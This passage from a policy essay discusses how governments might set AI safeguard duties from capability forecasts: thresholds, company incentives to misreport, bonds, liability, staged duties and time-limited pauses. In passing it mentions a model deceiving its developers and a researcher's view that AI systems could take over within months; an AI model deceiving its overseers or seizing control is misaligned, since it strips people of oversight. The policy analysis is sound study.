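The joint threshold also depends on whether anyone can repair the damage later. If a government could undo 90 percent of the harm afterwards, acting early would avoid only $30 billion and the threshold would be 10 percent, ignoring the cost of the repair. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if the model would have helped doctors treat patients who die in the meantime, and that loss should count against acting early.

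### Reasons to understate and to overstate

A company that reports a low capability avoids duties. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up in its research below a factor of two, while a figure it kept private implied 1.97. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks in its safety framework. Forecasters had given a 40 percent chance that OpenAI's persuasion rating would rise to high, and after the removal nobody could settle the question. Neither case proves an intention to mislead, but both show how much discretion a company has when it sets the scale and rates itself on it.

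Companies have reported unwelcome results more readily than many people expected. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters got the Cybench score wrong partly because they assumed developers would keep quiet about hacking ability. The forecasters also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks to high, which it did. Companies may report such results partly because strong scores help sell models.

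The need to raise money gives AI companies a reason to predict fast progress. Anthropic officially predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at about 6 percent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one correct prediction among five settled public ones, and the misses include a prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code. The sample is small, and an anonymous tracker chose it. Todd found that company leaders' forecasts were only a little early. Anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well, so hype can't account for much of the error in forecasts over that period.

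A leading company might also exaggerate danger to get rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. The evidence for this is much weaker. Company leaders have asked for rules and slowdowns, but they would also do so if they believed their own warnings. Critics have so far offered no evidence comparable to the interviews in which transit planners described revising their forecasts under pressure.

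A company can gain by telling investors that a breakthrough will come too early and regulators that it will come too late, so a government could require it to give both the same forecast. A company that promised shareholders a breakthrough in 12 months could not then tell the regulator to expect it in 36.

### Paying after the fact

Of these devices, the true-up carries over worst to forecasts of AI capability, because no later payment can bring back people killed in an epidemic or recover a model's weights once terrorists have copied them. A true-up could compensate a developer for an unnecessary delay, so it can correct at most one of the two errors.

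Checking a forecast requires a reliable figure for what happened. METR used to measure how much AI speeds up programmers by giving them tasks to do with and without it. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called this method unreliable. Some developers had declined to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. Many also now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to time a single task.

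A posted bond is money that a developer loses if its forecast fails, and liability is a duty to pay for the harm. Both work where the outcome is visible and the developer can afford to pay. For example, a developer could post $100 million on its forecast that none of its models will pass a certain hacking test within a year. It would then have a reason not to run the test, so someone else would have to run it.

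Bonds and liability fail for the largest harms. In the illustration, the developer would have to face a $200 billion loss from a disaster before it lowered its threshold from 10 percent to 1 percent. Anthropic, one of the richest developers, had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit in September. Liability beyond what a company can pay does not affect its choices, and victims would not receive the excess.

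Compensating developers for false alarms would make them less inclined to hide capabilities. If taxpayers covered half of the $2 billion, the developer's threshold would fall to 5 percent. But if they covered all of it, the developer would have no financial reason to avoid building models that set off alarms.

It is also hard to define a false alarm. At a threshold of 1 percent, about 99 in 100 alarms would not be followed by a disaster, and if the developer adds safeguards during the delay, nobody can tell whether they prevented one. The government could limit payment to cases where later tests show that the model lacked the dangerous ability. That would give the developer a reason to want the model to do badly, so the developer shouldn't run those tests either.

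### Getting an honest forecast

A regulator can learn what a developer believes about the near future by offering it a choice of contracts. Suppose each developer can either build safeguards now for $50 million, or wait and pay a $500 million penalty if its model passes a danger test within the year. A developer that puts the chance of the penalty above 10 percent will build now, so the regulator can infer that a developer that waits thinks the chance is lower.

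The same menu can't reveal beliefs about rare events. Separating developers who put the probability above 0.1 percent from those who put it below would require a $50 billion penalty, which few could pay. Like the energy companies that Ofgem regulates, a developer can also influence the evidence, in this case by choosing when to finish training or how hard to look for the ability.

Independent forecasters have no model to sell, but over the period Todd scored, superforecasters were less accurate than people who did have one. Access to internal data explains some of the gap. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because METR had seen internal data at Anthropic, which Anthropic had shared voluntarily. A rule that relies on outsiders would have to require companies to give them that access.

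Regulators also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an epidemic if a company sells a model without safeguards. Alexander writes that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. People may also find conditional questions hard. The first biology panel's median forecast was that the risk would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent once AI matched the top virologists. After o3 had done so, the second panel's median was still 0.3 percent. The panels had different members and slightly different questions, but a government that had set its trigger using the first forecast would have found little support in the second.

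A regulator that bought the best AI forecasting system might be buying it from a company it regulates, so the forecasts might not be independent. AI forecasters had roughly caught up with superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's standard test, and the leading entries included some from xAI and Google DeepMind (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

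### Staged duties and a way out

Staged duties carry over best, because a weak forecast is enough to justify a cheap precaution. The first biology panel considered a world in which AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic in that world at 1.25 percent, or 0.4 percent if developers blocked attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If an epidemic cost $1 trillion, that reduction would be worth $8.5 billion a year there. If the precautions cost $100 million a year, they would be worth having once the chance of such a world passed about 1.2 percent. The two costs are illustrative and the risks are opinions, but the gap between $8.5 billion and $100 million is wide enough to allow for large errors in the costs or the risks.

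Staging fails if a model passes through the stages faster than people can meet each stage's duties. A three-month warning is no use to a developer that needs nine months to build safeguards, and the programming forecast for 2030 was out of date within weeks. The early stages should therefore include funding for the work that takes longest, such as protecting weights against theft, even when the forecast that triggers those stages is poor.

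A release condition like the one Abaluck proposes limits the cost of a pause triggered too early, since the developer can start working to meet it on the first day and lenders can judge how long the pause will last. A time limit protects the developer further, for example by ending the pause after 90 days unless the regulator renews it with new evidence.

The time limit shifts some risk back to the public, because a slow or understaffed regulator could let a justified pause lapse. The condition for ending a pause also has to be testable. A regulator can check that "the safeguards held against 50 skilled attackers for a month", but no test can yet show that "the model will not deceive its developers". A pause that depended on the second condition would either never end or end whenever the company said so. OpenAI's removal of its persuasion category is a good reason not to let the company write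 the condition.

### The case against acting on forecasts

Critics can argue that such rules entrench large firms. If forecasting, audits and record-keeping cost $20 million a year, that is 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million. Bonds add to small companies' disadvantage because rich companies can post them more easily. The usual reply is to exempt small developers, as California does by applying its heavier duties only to those with revenue above $500 million. That protects competition at some risk to the public, because a small company can own a dangerous model. A regulator could instead pay for small developers' tests at taxpayers' expense.

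The objection about unaccountable judgement is harder to answer. A panel could stop a company's work because of a probability that can never be checked against an outcome, and the choice of panel largely decides the result. In the spring of 2026, the institute's median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it comes this century. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that many others remain sceptical. Some forecasters also campaign, as Lifland and colleagues did when they called for an industry-wide pause in the same post as their forecast. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it would make it awkward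 for a regulator to adopt.

Supporters can partly answer this by dividing the work between politicians and forecasters. Elected politicians can set the threshold, which means judging how to weigh lost business against lost lives. Forecasters can supply only the probability and publish their reasons and past scores. A company could appeal to a court or a second panel. But none of this gives forecasters a track record of predicting catastrophes, so the probability would still rest on argument.

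The other reply is that waiting for tests doesn't spare a government from judging the risk. In *Optimal Inventory Policy*, a planner who accepts some chance of running out implicitly sets a price on shortages. Similarly, a government that requires nothing until a test shows that a model is dangerous is acting as if the risk during the months needed to build safeguards were too small to justify paying for them earlier. Recent forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low, so those months may come sooner than the government expects, and the public would bear the risk during them. This argument is strong for precautions that take a long time and cost little. It is much weaker for a long pause based on one panel's forecast, because a pause costs far more and the same forecasters overestimated fivefold how much AI could help a novice in a laboratory.
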